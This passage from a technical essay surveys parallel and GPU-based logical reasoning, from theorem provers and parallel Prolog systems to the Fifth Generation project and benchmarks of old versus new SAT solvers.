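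On most problems, then, a prover does better when it derives fewer clauses. Hajdu, Kovács and Rawson (2024), in *Rewriting and Inductive Reasoning*, found an exception in proofs by induction, where the usual restrictions can prevent Vampire from deriving a lemma it needs. They loosened the restrictions slightly, and Vampire got better at these proofs. Faster hardware might let provers run with even looser restrictions, though the number of extra clauses would grow quickly.

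### Many processors on one theorem

Another way to avoid the conflicts is to give each processor its own clauses. Bonacina's Clause-Diffusion method does this and also divides the work. Each clause belongs to one process. Every process gets a copy, but only the owner may rewrite the clause with superposition.

Peers-mcd, a Clause-Diffusion version of the prover EQP, sometimes achieved a speed-up greater than the number of processes. It did so on two lemmas that make up two-thirds of the proof with which EQP settled the Robbins problem, a question in algebra open since 1933. Such speed-ups are possible because the parallel prover carries out a different search. In these cases, it derived fewer clauses than EQP and found a different proof. The speed-up also means that EQP's search order was poor for those lemmas, and that a single processor alternating between the parallel searches would have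 beaten EQP.

The speed-ups were irregular for the same reason. On some problems, two processes did better than one but four did worse than two, since adding a process changes how the clauses are divided. But *Report on ICOT*, about the Japanese institute behind the Fifth Generation project, describes a prover called MGTP that first solved a set of hard problems with very poor parallel speed-up and later with near-linear speed-up. Bonacina writes that research on parallel first-order provers had more or less stopped by the early 2000s.

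Today's provers mostly use portfolios of different strategies, as many parallel SAT solvers do. *A Multithreaded Vampire with Shared Persistent Grounding* (Rawson and Reger, 2021) measured how a portfolio scales when its strategies run as threads in one program, using 500 competition problems with a limit of 60 seconds each.

| Threads | Problems solved, out of 500 | Seconds for the 352 problems solved in every run | Speed-up over one thread |
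| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 399 | 2,187 | 1 |
| 2 | 413 | 987 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 412 | 520 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 413 | 539 | 4.1 |
| 8 | 402 | 533 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 404 | 534 | 4.1 |

The speed-up stops at four threads, possibly because the chip has only four cores. Rawson and Reger describe it as an eight-core CPU, but the model they name, Intel's i7-6700, has four cores that each run two threads. The more important result is that the prover ran four times faster with four threads but solved only 13 more problems than with one.

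Vampire's threads also had to wait for one another. The program stores each distinct term only once, so it can recognise equal terms by their memory addresses. The threads share this store, and a thread must hold a lock to add a term to it. Rawson and Reger left each thread its own indexes, because sharing them correctly and efficiently would be enormously difficult. Vampire's older design, which runs each strategy in a separate process, solved 424 problems, 11 more than the threaded version.

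Sharing clauses could still help, as it does in SAT solving, but Tammet (2024, *Experiments in sharing clauses*) knows of no leading first-order prover that passes clauses from one run to the next, except possibly through Vampire's propositional methods. Rawson and Reger tried a limited form of sharing. They replaced the variables in every thread's clauses with constants and sent the results to a single SAT solver, which could find a contradiction by combining clauses from different strategies. Versions of this method solved 12 problems that Vampire missed without it, and one proof took 1.6 seconds instead of 25, but the extra work slowed Vampire down on most problems.

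### First-order reasoning on GPUs

Heemstra's experiment in *Hardware accelerated intelligent theorem proving* (2024) closely resembles the online suggestion to explore a million branches of inference for one second. The prover runs entirely on a GPU and works backwards from the goal, somewhat as Prolog does. For each theorem, it makes a million attempts of up to 64 random steps. Heemstra represents terms in an especially uniform way in the hope of reducing divergence.

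On an RTX 3080, a consumer GPU, the prover spent about one second per theorem and made 64 million inferences per second. According to Heemstra, this is at least as fast as the best existing provers on comparable hardware. But the prover found fewer proofs than they do, proving 4,783 of 32,444 theorems, or about 15%.

Random search is part of the reason. Heemstra says that the standard method, which tries all short proofs before longer ones, would work far better but is harder to program on a GPU. The search improved when a small neural network, trained on successful proofs, scored which pairs of literals were worth combining. Heemstra computed these scores in advance so that they wouldn't slow the search. The prover then found 5,698 proofs, including 965 it had missed before, but it no longer found 50 of the earlier ones.

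Heemstra's figures also give a less optimistic estimate for the brute-force example. At 64 million steps per second, trying one given clause against a million stored ones would take about 16 milliseconds, over 9,000 times the minimum time set by Rubin's bandwidth. The RTX 3080 is a much older and smaller chip, but most of the gap must come from the work of unification and how the program uses the GPU.

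*End-to-End Differentiable Proving* (2017) made unification itself into regular arithmetic. Each symbol becomes a list of numbers, and two symbols match to a degree that depends on the distance between their lists. If a and b are the lists, then

distance² = |a|² + |b|² − 2 a·b

The program can compute the last term for all pairs of goals and rules with one matrix multiplication. But this kind of unification never fails completely. "Grandfather" may match "grandpa" almost perfectly and "spring" very slightly. Such partial matches are useful for guessing missing facts but don't give a proof.

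Exact rewriting can also run on a GPU. *Term Rewriting on GPUs* (2020) gives each thread one term, stored in flat arrays, and all the threads repeatedly check whether they can rewrite theirs. This keeps thousands of threads from competing for a shared work queue. The method suits programs written as equations, because programmers can make sure that no two equations apply to overlapping parts of a term. Theorem provers can't rule out such overlaps. Bonacina gives the equations f(Z, e) = Z and f(l(X, Y), Y) = X, which both apply to the term f(l(a, e), e). The first turns it into l(a, e) and the second into a, so two threads can't both rewrite it. Superposition looks for such overlaps because they reveal new equations, in this case l(a, e) = a.

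*Generative Logic* (2025) presents a reasoning engine that avoids some of these difficulties by design. It divides its search into blocks, keeps their data in memory of a fixed size, and finds matches through hash tables. Part of this matching can run on a GPU, and a final sort ensures that the result doesn't depend on which thread finishes first. The engine's designers propose a special chip for the same work, but they haven't yet tried the design, even on a reprogrammable chip.

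There seem to be no published results for a GPU prover that proves as many general first-order theorems as Vampire or E. Such a prover may still be possible, since few people have tried to build one and Heemstra's prover lacked several standard techniques. To be competitive, a GPU prover would need to simplify its clauses and choose well among them, as well as unify quickly.

### Finding proofs and checking them

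Checking a proof is much easier to divide among processors than finding one. *Lean on Vampire Proofs* (2026) describes a system that translates Vampire's proofs into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Vampire has about 200 inference rules, and an error in any of them could produce a false proof, so the system turns each step into a small theorem for Lean to verify. Because the premises and conclusion of every step are already known, a checker can in principle verify the steps in any order.

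A single proof rarely needs much hardware. The mathematician Terence Tao challenged people to improve a Vampire proof that had only 62 steps. Kondylidou and colleagues split it into lemmas, gave those to two provers, and cut the proof to 20 steps. Parallel checking is more useful when a system produces many proofs, as language models do.

Many recent AI provers pair a language model, which proposes proofs or single steps, with Lean, which rejects the wrong ones. The model runs on GPUs and Lean on CPUs. In *BFS-Prover* (2025), each machine has eight A100 GPUs, each running a copy of the model, and 128 CPU cores that run 96 proof searches at once. Each search works on its own theorem and gets possible next steps from the GPUs. The machines don't need to communicate, so adding machines increases the number of theorems the system can attempt almost in proportion, but doesn't shorten the search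 for any one theorem.

*What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) reports the computing time needed to generate proofs and to check them. Its benchmark has 5,700 problems and allows 64 attempts at each, or 364,800 attempts in all. A model that writes proofs directly took four to five H100-days to generate them. Lean took about a second to check each attempt, or about four CPU-days in total, and the checks could run in parallel because they are independent.

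Models that reason in ordinary language before writing a proof take 7 to 10 seconds per attempt on the same GPU. At that rate, the full benchmark would need 30 to 42 GPU-days, while checking proofs of similar length would still take about four CPU-days. Moving Lean to a GPU would then save little time, even if someone managed it.

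## Parallel Prolog and the machines built for logic

In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers ran Prolog on parallel computers that suited it much better than GPUs do. Each processor was a complete CPU that could follow its own branch of a search, so divergence wasn't a problem. Their results therefore show more directly than GPU results how much parallel work logic programs contain.

### Ways to split one query

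Suppose two of the town's taps are broken, one at the fountain and one at the school, and there are two plumbers:

```
job(P, W)  if  broken(P) and plumber(W) and covers(W, P)

broken(fountain)
broken(school)
plumber(ana)
plumber(ben)
covers(ben, school)
```

The query job(P, W) is a request for a broken tap P and a plumber W who covers that place. Prolog replaces the query with the rule's three conditions and solves them from left to right, trying the facts from top to bottom. It sets P to fountain and W to ana, then finds no fact that matches covers(ana, fountain). It goes back to its latest choice and tries Ben, who doesn't cover the fountain either. Then it goes back further, sets P to school and tries Ana again. She doesn't cover the school, but Ben does, so the fourth combination succeeds.

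Or-parallelism means trying alternative rules or facts for one goal at the same time. One processor could take the fountain and another the school, and each would have only two plumbers to try.

And-parallelism means solving several goals of one rule at the same time. The goals broken(P) and plumber(W) have no variable in common, so two processors can solve them without interfering, which is called independent and-parallelism. The goals plumber(W) and covers(W, P) share W, so solving them together is dependent and-parallelism and needs some coordination. Dovier and colleagues describe two ways to coordinate the processors. They can work separately and compare their answers at the end, but then one may find Ana and the other Ben. Or one goal can produce values while the other waits for them. This works well when the first goal produces a long list, because the second can use one item while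 the first finds the next.

A machine can also compare each argument of a goal with the corresponding argument of a fact in parallel, for instance W with ben while it compares P with school. These comparisons are so small that they need a processor with several unification units, and Dovier and colleagues report that research on parallel logic programming mostly focused on other methods.

The best way to speed up this query is to solve covers(W, P) first, which takes only one processor. Only one fact matches that goal, so solving it sets W to ben and P to school, and the other two goals only have to confirm those values. Solving goals with at most one match before all others is called the Andorra principle. The parallel system Andorra-I used it, but it also helps ordinary Prolog because it removes branches from the search rather than dividing them among processors.

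### Keeping the branches apart

The difficulty in or-parallelism is where to store the variables. The branches of a search don't need each other's results, but they can share a variable. In the plumber query, P exists before the search splits, and then it has to equal fountain in one branch and school in the other.

Sequential Prolog can keep P in a single memory location because it explores one branch at a time. When it sets P to fountain, it records the change on a list called the trail, which it uses to erase the value when it backtracks. Two processors using the same location would overwrite each other's values. Copying all the variables for every branch at every choice would avoid this, but the stored terms can be so large that the copying could take longer than the search.

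Aurora, a system built jointly by groups in Britain, Sweden and the United States, gives each processor a private array for such values. The shared memory location for P holds only a position in the array, where each processor looks up its own value. This extra step makes reading a variable slower. A processor that moves to another part of the search must also replace the old branch's values in its array with the new branch's. *Contributions To Or-Parallel Logic Programming* (Szeredi, 1997) reports that Aurora on one processor was about 25% slower than SICStus, the sequential Prolog system it was based on.

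Muse, from the Swedish Institute of Computer Science, gives each processor its own copy of Prolog's working memory, so reading a variable is as fast as in ordinary Prolog. When a processor runs out of work, it copies the state of a busy one, except for the parts they already have in common. *Full Prolog and Scheduling Or-Parallelism in Muse* (Ali and Karlsson, 1990) reports that adapting SICStus Prolog in this way adds an overhead of only 3–5%, though copying adds more time whenever processors share work.

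Two Muse processors with copies of the same branch must still coordinate which one takes each untried alternative. They can do this quickly through shared memory, but in a cluster of separate computers they would have to exchange messages every time. PALS, a later system for clusters, divides the alternatives when it copies the state. If eight of ten broken taps were still untried, each processor might get four and could start the next without checking with the other. If the division turns out to be uneven, the processor that finishes first has to request more work.

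Another scheme avoids copying by having each processor repeat the steps that lead to its branch. Pontelli, Villaverde and colleagues (2006), in *PALS*, object that these steps may take hours yet produce very little data, which would take almost no time to copy. They also cite theoretical work showing that no scheme can avoid all the overhead.

Some parts of Prolog also depend on the order of the search. A program may print a message, change a stored fact, or use a command called "cut" to discard the remaining alternatives. To behave exactly like sequential Prolog, a processor must wait to print until every earlier branch has finished. A cut on an early branch can also waste the work other processors have done on branches that sequential Prolog would never have reached.

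### Programs with much search and programs with little

Szeredi's tests of Aurora on a Sequent Symmetry, a computer with many processors and one shared memory, show how much the speed-up depends on task size. A task is a continuous stretch of work by one processor, and a procedure call is roughly one attempt to solve a goal.

| Program | Procedure calls per task | Speed-up on 20 processors over Aurora on one |
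| --- | --- | --- |
| Placing eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another | 92 | 18.5 |
| Planning a holiday | 48 | 13.5 |
| Solving a logic puzzle | 39 | 14.5 |
| Answering a database query about European countries | 18 | 9.5 |
| Parsing the English sentence that expresses that query | 12 | 9.2 |

Switching to a new task took about as long as 7 to 10 procedure calls. In the parsing program, whose tasks averaged only 12 calls, the processors together spent more time switching than sequential SICStus needed to run the whole program. Simulations suggested that all five programs had enough branches for at least 20 processors, so small tasks were a bigger obstacle than a shortage of branches.

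Muse takes work from the bottom of a branch, near where a processor is already searching, and shares several choices at a time. Aurora's earlier schedulers took one choice at a time from the top. In later tests on a BBN Butterfly, a larger multiprocessor, Muse was faster than Aurora on many programs, though finding and starting a task still took the time of 8 to 26 procedure calls. In an example session in SICS's documentation, Muse finds all 724 solutions of a queens problem in 10.4 seconds with one processor and 2.76 seconds with five, a speed-up of 3.8.

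Some programs had little work that could run in parallel. Lindholm (1988) reported that with five workers on a six-processor machine, the eight-queens program ran 4.88 times faster than with one worker. A program called "farmer" ran only 1.69 times faster, barely better than the 1.63 it reached with three workers.

PALS gives similar results on a more recent cluster. Pontelli and colleagues compared each run with PALS on a single processor, which was about 10% slower than the sequential Prolog system it was built on.

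| Program | Seconds on one processor | Speed-up on 8 processors | Speed-up on 32 processors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding Costas sequences of length 9, used in signal processing | 412.6 | 7.8 | 29.3 |
| Finding a knight's path over a 5 × 5 chessboard | 160.0 | 7.7 | 19.4 |
| Checking the safety of a train controller | 13.6 | 6.7 | 16.8 |
| Placing ten queens | 4.6 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| Placing eight queens | 0.19 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

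The search for Costas sequences achieved over 90% of the ideal speed-up on 32 processors. The eight-queens program gained nothing and was slightly slower on eight processors than on one, although the paper reports no slow-downs. Aurora's eight-queens program had taken 29 seconds on one processor. It used a more wasteful method, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but a fast processor clearly leaves less running time in which to make up for the delay of sending work elsewhere. An 8-puzzle program, which slides numbered tiles into order, ran 8.9 times faster on 16 processors but only 4.7 times faster on 32. Pontelli and colleagues attribute this to the program's small number of choices and to how the work happened to be divided.

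Or-parallelism does little to speed up a program that calculates one answer with little search, but and-parallelism sometimes can. To sort a list, for example, a program can split it and sort the parts independently. &-Prolog, a system from the University of Texas at Austin, ran such independent goals in parallel. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) describes it as the first and-parallel extension of the standard Prolog design to achieve effective speed-ups on shared-memory machines. Before running two goals together, such a system has to make sure that they won't try to set the same variable, and this often isn't clear from the program's text. Programmers can mark the safe cases, or a compiler can work out some of them in advance.

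Some larger applications also ran much faster in parallel. A program that parsed English sentences ran 9 to 11 times faster on 12 processors. Another program studied the structure of a semigroup (an algebraic object) with 102,303 elements. It had 2,844 independent calculations to do and ran 23.4 times faster on 24 processors, which cut the time from nearly two hours to under five minutes.

Rewriting one expert system sped it up more than running it on extra processors did. The system looked for faults in concrete piles, the columns that support a building's foundations. The original program kept changing stored facts to track the best results so far, and it ran no faster on 11 processors than on one. The team removed the need for those changes, used integers instead of slow floating-point numbers, and reordered the facts' arguments so that Prolog could find the facts faster. This cut the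 time on one processor from 173 seconds to 8.13 seconds, a speed-up of 21. Running the new program on 11 processors made it another 9.5 times faster, cutting the time to 0.85 seconds.

These machines were tiny compared with a GPU, so near-perfect speed-ups on 20 or 32 processors don't show that a program could use thousands. Aurora split its eight-queens search into 1,822 tasks in total, about a fifth of the warps a B200 can hold. A larger board would provide more branches but also take up more memory. The small tasks in the parsing and database programs would be an even greater problem. Still, the results show that Prolog is not sequential by nature, since many real programs contained plenty of independent search that ordinary CPUs could run in parallel.

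### How much time faster unification could save

By 1986 engineers had also found that a Prolog interpreter on a VAX 11/780, a common minicomputer of the time, typically spent 55–70% of its running time on unification.

The Berkeley PLM, a processor designed for Prolog, had special instructions for unification, so a simulator could measure them separately. The result differs a good deal depending on whether it counts how many of the executed instructions were for unification or how many microcycles they took, which measures time.

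| Test program | Share of instructions | Share of time | Limit on speed-up if unification took no time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| deriv | 60% | 23% | 1.3 |
| quicksort | 56% | 38% | 1.6 |
| mu | 27% | 44% | 1.8 |
| serialize | 63% | 45% | 1.8 |
| query | 42% | 46% | 1.9 |
| nreverse | 60% | 52% | 2.1 |

The limits in the last column follow from Amdahl's law. They are based on the share of running time rather than the number of instructions, because some instructions take longer than others. If unification takes 60% of the time, as it might have on the VAX, making it infinitely fast would speed up the whole program by a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.6), or 2.5. At 70%, the limit is 3.3.

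A real machine with several unification units would gain less. Suppose a program has to unify

```
f(A, B, B, D)
f(X, X, Y, Y)
```

It can compare the first and third pairs together, because A and X are unrelated to B and Y. But the second pair links B with X, and the fourth links D with Y, which now equals B. Comparing these two at once could produce conflicting values, so the four comparisons take three steps, and the speed-up is at most 4/3. The 1984 theorem on unification describes the extreme case.

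Most unifications in ordinary Prolog programs seem easier to divide than this one, but they have few arguments. If three units made every unification three times faster and unification took 60% of the time, the whole program would run 1 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 1.7, times faster. Keeping track of choices, managing memory and doing arithmetic would take most of the remaining time. To gain much more, a machine has to run whole branches or goals in parallel, including this other work.

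The percentages come from old Prolog systems and small programs, and a modern theorem prover or rule engine may divide its time quite differently.

### Answer sets and constraints on GPUs

Research on parallel Prolog has since moved to multicore processors and clusters, and most Prolog systems now let programmers create threads and send messages between them. The programmer chooses what to run in parallel, whereas Aurora and Muse parallelized programs automatically. Two systems that grew out of the earlier research are still in use: SICStus, which began as a platform for or-parallelism, and Ciao, which developed from &-Prolog.

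The older results don't automatically apply to newer computers. By the late 1990s, processors had become much faster, but memory and the connections between processors hadn't kept up. A processor waiting for data from another could therefore have run more instructions in that time than one on a Sequent Symmetry.

GPU researchers have mostly turned to relatives of Prolog that don't use its depth-first search through nested terms. Datalog is one, and answer set programming is another. An answer set program can contain rules with "not", such as

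```
pump_on     if  not valve_open
valve_open  if  not pump_on
```

This program has two answer sets. In one, the pump is on and the valve is closed, and in the other, the pump is off and the valve is open. Solvers look for such sets much as SAT solvers look for assignments.

They must also rule out circular support. If the only rules about a and b are "a if b" and "b if a", setting both to true satisfies the rules, but neither has an independent reason to be true. A sequential solver such as CLASP checks separately for such circles. YASMIN, the GPU solver presented in *GPU-based parallelism for ASP-solving* (2019), builds its answers in a way that makes this check unnecessary. It also replaces CLASP's step-by-step analysis of conflicts with a parallel procedure. Its designers kept the general plan of a conflict-driven solver but had to change some of the main algorithms to suit the GPU.

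Like Prolog, constraint solvers search for values that satisfy a set of conditions. They remove impossible values after each choice. Talbot, Pinel and Bouvry (2022), in *A Variant of Concurrent Constraint Programming on GPU*, argue that such solvers make poor use of GPUs partly because their designers thought in terms of sequential computation. They started instead from a simple parallel language that needs no locks and used it to develop the GPU solver Turbo. They report that Turbo compares well with a parallel solver on a CPU.

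*GPU Accelerated Compact-Table Propagation* (2025) covers a common kind of condition, a table that lists every allowed combination of values. Suppose a timetable has a table with three rows, which allow Ana to work at the school on Monday, at the school on Tuesday, or at the fountain on Friday. If Friday becomes impossible, the solver deletes the third row and can then rule out the fountain, because no remaining row contains it. With a large table, a GPU can check many rows at once. The GPU version was faster than a serial version of the same method, and in some tests much faster than Gecode, a leading CPU solver that uses more sophisticated techniques. The GPU version scaled especially well as problems grew, as one would expect when growth adds more work to do in parallel rather than more steps to do in sequence.

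None of these GPU systems runs ordinary Prolog programs. They show that related kinds of reasoning can run on a GPU once researchers redesign the algorithms, but a general Prolog system would still have to handle nested terms, unequal branches and commands that depend on the order of the search.

### The Fifth Generation project

The largest attempt to build computers for logic began in Japan in 1982. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) with Japanese computer companies and planned a ten-year project to build a parallel computer that would use logic programs to reason over large stores of knowledge.

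The planners measured speed in logical inferences per second, where an inference is roughly one application of a rule. A typical workstation could do about 100,000 per second, and the new machine was supposed to do between 100 million and a billion, or 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. They expected to reach that speed by running one logic program on large numbers of processors in parallel.

At first the project planned to run Prolog itself in parallel. That changed after Ehud Shapiro visited ICOT in 1982 and invented Concurrent Prolog there. Kazunori Ueda then designed a related language, Guarded Horn Clauses, and the project based its main language, KL1, on it.

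In these languages, every goal is a process that can run in parallel with the others. Processes communicate through shared variables, and a process that needs a value waits until another supplies it. This makes dependent and-parallelism a natural part of the language and suits programs with many cooperating parts, such as an operating system.

However, the languages give up Prolog's automatic search. When several rules fit a goal, the process commits to one and never returns to the others. In a direct translation of the plumber program, broken(P) might set P to the fountain. No plumber covers the fountain, so the query would fail even though Ben can repair the tap at the school. A programmer can still search for other answers in such a language, but has to write the search explicitly, for example by creating a process for each tap.

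The project built five models of its Parallel Inference Machine. It also produced a database system, a legal reasoning program, software for biology and the theorem prover MGTP. It had cost a little under ¥57 billion, or about $320 million, by the time it ended in 1994. It trained many researchers and advanced concurrent logic programming, but the machines had no commercial success. A government committee judged that the project had made major contributions to computing, though the committee's members had a strong interest in justifying the expense.

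One explanation for the commercial failure is that ordinary processors improved too quickly. If they doubled in speed every 18 months, they would be about 100 times faster after ten years. A machine that reached the lower target of 1,000 times the speed of a 1982 workstation would then be only about ten times as fast as a new workstation, with many more processors and much less software. Workstations from other companies soon outperformed the project's own.

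Aurora's results support this explanation, although Aurora ran full Prolog on commercial hardware. With 20 processors, it was four to seven times faster than Quintus Prolog, one of the fastest commercial systems, on a Sun 3/75 workstation. But the 20-processor machine cost about ten times as much as a fast workstation. On the semigroup problem, Aurora with 24 processors was only 3.7 times faster than Quintus on a newer Sun-compatible machine, so a single processor with good software was about as fast as six of Aurora's. Szeredi says Aurora wasn't competitive mainly because multiprocessors were expensive and didn't keep up with the yearly gains of ordinary processors. Aurora's slower Prolog engine was another reason.

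A second explanation is the choice of language. KL1 gave up automatic search, one of the main reasons to use logic programming for AI, and the project went through several languages, each with its own limitations. This probably made the machines less useful, but it can't be the full explanation. Lisp, the main language of AI research in the United States, had none of KL1's restrictions, yet the companies that built computers for it also lost their market to ordinary workstations.

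The lack of attractive applications is harder to separate from the other two causes. The project had working programs, but apparently none that gave customers a reason to buy a special computer. A machine that could do something valuable and otherwise impossible might have sold despite a high price. But customers had little reason to wait for better applications on the special machine if an ordinary workstation could run the same program a year later.

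Competition from ordinary processors seems the strongest explanation, since it fits the Japanese machines, the Lisp machines and Aurora. If it's right, the project's failure is little evidence about whether logic can use parallel hardware. Clock speeds largely stopped rising in the 2000s, so a parallel machine no longer has to compete with a single processor that doubles in speed every couple of years. A symbolic AI company today also wouldn't have to pay for developing a new chip, because gamers and neural network companies already pay for the development of GPUs.

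### Why a thousand rules don't give a thousandfold speed-up

Production systems such as OPS5, which many expert systems used, were another obvious candidate for parallel machines in the 1980s. An OPS5 program repeatedly finds all the rules whose conditions hold, chooses one and carries out its actions.

In the 1980s, Anoop Gupta, Charles Forgy and Allen Newell found that the real speed-up from matching rules in parallel was limited to less than tenfold. This was true even though matching takes most of the time and each rule can be matched independently, so that a program with 1,000 rules could in principle use 1,000 processors.

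The reason is that good sequential programs avoid most of the matching. OPS5 stores which conditions already hold, and when a fact changes, it updates only the rules that mention it. If a rule switches on a pump, the program doesn't need to recheck rules about billing or staff holidays. Each change affects only a few rules, and some take more work to update than others. If 30 rules need updating but one accounts for a fifth of the work, 30 processors can finish at most five times faster than a single processor unless they also divide the work within that rule.

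Each cycle also changes only a few facts, and then all the processors wait while the program chooses the next rule. Unlike Datalog, OPS5 can't safely carry out several rules at once, because its rules can delete facts.

A parallel machine that matched every rule from scratch would mostly do work that a good CPU program skips, as with watched literals in SAT solvers. The result also depends less on the small machines of the 1980s than the Prolog measurements do, because a rule doesn't affect more facts on a larger machine. Affecting more facts would require a different kind of program, with many changes in each cycle.

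### A processor for every concept

The Connection Machine, designed by Danny Hillis and built by the company Thinking Machines, had far more processors than the Prolog computers. The first model had up to 65,536 very simple ones, which all carried out the same instruction at the same time. In this respect it was closer to a modern GPU than to Aurora's hardware.

One of its intended uses was to search semantic networks, which store knowledge as concepts connected by links. One link might record that a canary is a kind of bird, and another that a bird is a kind of animal. The machine can give each concept its own processor and use the connections between processors as the links.

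To find all yellow birds, the machine puts one mark on "bird" and another on "yellow". In each step, every marked processor passes its mark to the more specific concepts below it. When the marks stop spreading, every processor checks whether it has both marks, and those that do report their concepts. The number of steps depends on the depth of the network, not its size. With a million concepts in 20 levels, the marks need about 20 steps to reach everything, if there are enough processors and the connections can carry the traffic.

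Simple queries of this kind therefore spread very well over thousands of processors, much like the question of which places the spring supplies.

Marks are less useful when a query has to keep several values together. Suppose someone wants to find people who live in the same town as their doctor. The machine can mark the towns where people live and the towns where doctors live, but a town with both marks may contain one person's home and a different person's doctor. The marks don't record which person they came from. To answer correctly, the machine has to carry the person's identity with each mark, and a town with 10,000 residents would then receive 10,000 identities instead of one bit. Modern Datalog engines store such combinations as rows in a table, so a GPU can still compare them in parallel, but it needs memory and bandwidth for every row.

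## What faster computers have bought over the decades

Ordinary processors beat the machines built for logic, but they also ran symbolic programs faster every year for about two decades. Researchers have since restored old solvers and old computers, so they can measure how much that speed helped.

### How far a thousandfold speed-up goes

Suppose a prover searches blindly and b rules fit at each step on average. This number is the branching factor. Searching to depth d takes about b^d steps, so a computer that is 1,000 times faster lets the prover go deeper by

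extra levels = log_b(1,000)

If b is 3, that is about 6 levels. If b is 1.1, because most steps leave only one choice, it is about 72.

A better method can increase search depth more than a faster computer does. With b = 3 and enough time for a million steps, the prover reaches a depth of about 12.6 on the old computer and 18.9 on the faster one. A method that rejects one choice in three, reducing b to 2, reaches 19.9 on the old computer. With that method, the same speed-up adds about 10 levels instead of 6.

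For neural networks, researchers have fitted formulas called scaling laws. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind published one of the best known in 2022, after training more than 400 language models of different sizes:

error = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. The error is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Later researchers corrected the constants but kept the form.

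Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to N × D, so a thousandfold increase lets both grow about 32-fold. For a model with a billion weights and 20 billion tokens, the formula gives an error of 2.58. With 1,000 times the computing power, the error falls to 2.00, which raises the typical probability of the right token from 7.6% to 13.5%. Another thousandfold increase would lower the error only to 1.80.

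Both kinds of program therefore get less and less from each extra unit of computing. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) report the same pattern in other fields. In weather forecasting, for example, they found that ten times the computing cuts the error in three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit. A thousand times the computing would cut it by one degree.

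Search and neural networks differ more in how widely the gain from extra computing applies. Searching six levels deeper helps with one theorem at most, because the next theorem needs its own search. It may not help even with the first, since the proof could lie ten levels beyond the old limit. Developers train a network once, and the lower error applies to all the kinds of text it learned from, so the same model can get better at translation, programming and answering questions. The formula doesn't predict how much better it gets at any of these, and the larger model needs about 32 times as much computing to run for each token.

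### Old solvers on new computers

Nobody can read off a real SAT solver's branching factor, but it is easy to count the problems it solves. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on a computer from each period. The old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and the new one, from 2019, had 3 GHz Xeon processors. Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems.

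| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 | 3 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 | 23 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 | 56 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 | 82 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 | 92 |
| Maple | 2019 | 77 | 195 | 118 |

On the new computer, the old solvers solved 27 more problems on average and the new solvers 97 more. The new solvers might have gained more on a harder collection, since they had already solved nearly all the problems in this one.

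Old solvers on the old computer solved an average of 53 problems. Replacing only the computer raised the average to 80, and replacing only the solvers raised it to 94. Replacing both raised it to 191, a gain about twice the sum of the two separate gains.

The branching-factor calculation predicts this pattern if newer solvers avoid more useless choices. But developers also tune their solvers to the computers of their day. Although Maple won a 2019 competition, it solved fewer problems than Glucose or CaDiCaL on the old computer. Fichte and colleagues suspect that tuning for modern hardware is one reason.

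The computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote his solvers in the same style and without hardware tricks, so they provide a partial check on the role of tuning. His plain backtracking solver, which doesn't learn clauses, solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one, while his CDCL solver went from 31 to 98. Tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference. Clause learning wasn't the only way to benefit from the new computer, though, because Knuth's backtracking solver went from 4 problems to 45 when another program simplified the formulas first.

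The figures for the oldest solvers are doubtful because Fichte and colleagues didn't check whether the answers were correct. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The SAT Museum*, call the experiment "bogus" for this reason. They found that zChaff declared in less than 0.1 seconds that one formula had a solution when it had none, and that Grasp made the same mistake. They found other contradictory answers on both old and new hardware, and say that correcting them makes the newer solvers look much better.

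Grasp may have gained so little partly because a quick wrong answer counts as a success on either computer. Biere and colleagues found that Grasp solved 35 of 300 competition problems from 2011, while Chaff, a close relative of zChaff, solved 103. But in the time-leap experiment, Grasp was ahead of zChaff on both computers. The comparison between siege and the newer solvers is probably more trustworthy, although nobody checked those answers in the experiment either.

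Fichte and colleagues left out parallel solvers because the old hardware lacked wide parallelism. Their experiment shows the gain from a faster single processor, and using many processors has helped less. According to KIT (2026), the German university whose researchers entered Mallob in the 2026 SAT Competition, the best solver on one core solved 276 problems with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. Mallob solved 300 with 32 cores and a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 301 with 800 cores and a limit of 200 seconds. In the time allowed, 800 cores could do five times as much work as 32, but they solved only one more problem, so their main benefit was a much shorter wait.

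### Twenty years of progress, or a factor of two

Kim and colleagues, arguing for their GPU-assisted solver GaloisSAT, write that the 2025 competition winner performs only about twice as well as the 2006 winner, MiniSat. They don't publish the measurements behind this comparison.

Biere and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion. Some prominent researchers had said that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in nearly two decades. To test this, Biere and colleagues repaired old competition winners and other historic solvers and ran them on identical computers from 2016, allowing 5,000 seconds per problem. *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution* (2023), a longer version of their conference talk, gives the full counts.

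| Solver | Year | Solved of 100 problems from 2002 | Solved of 400 problems from 2020 | Solved of 400 problems from 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grasp | 1997 | 3 | 14 | 7 |
| Chaff | 2001 | 32 | 24 | 47 |
| MiniSat | 2006 | 61 | 89 | 147 |
| Glucose | 2011 | 75 | 140 | 191 |
| Lingeling | 2014 | 74 | 162 | 205 |
| A version of Maple | 2019 | 80 | 206 | 245 |
| A version of Kissat | 2022 | 80 | 277 | 281 |

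The hardware is the same throughout this table, so all the progress comes from software. Biere and colleagues see a jump every three to five years, including one around 2006, when solvers began to simplify formulas before searching.

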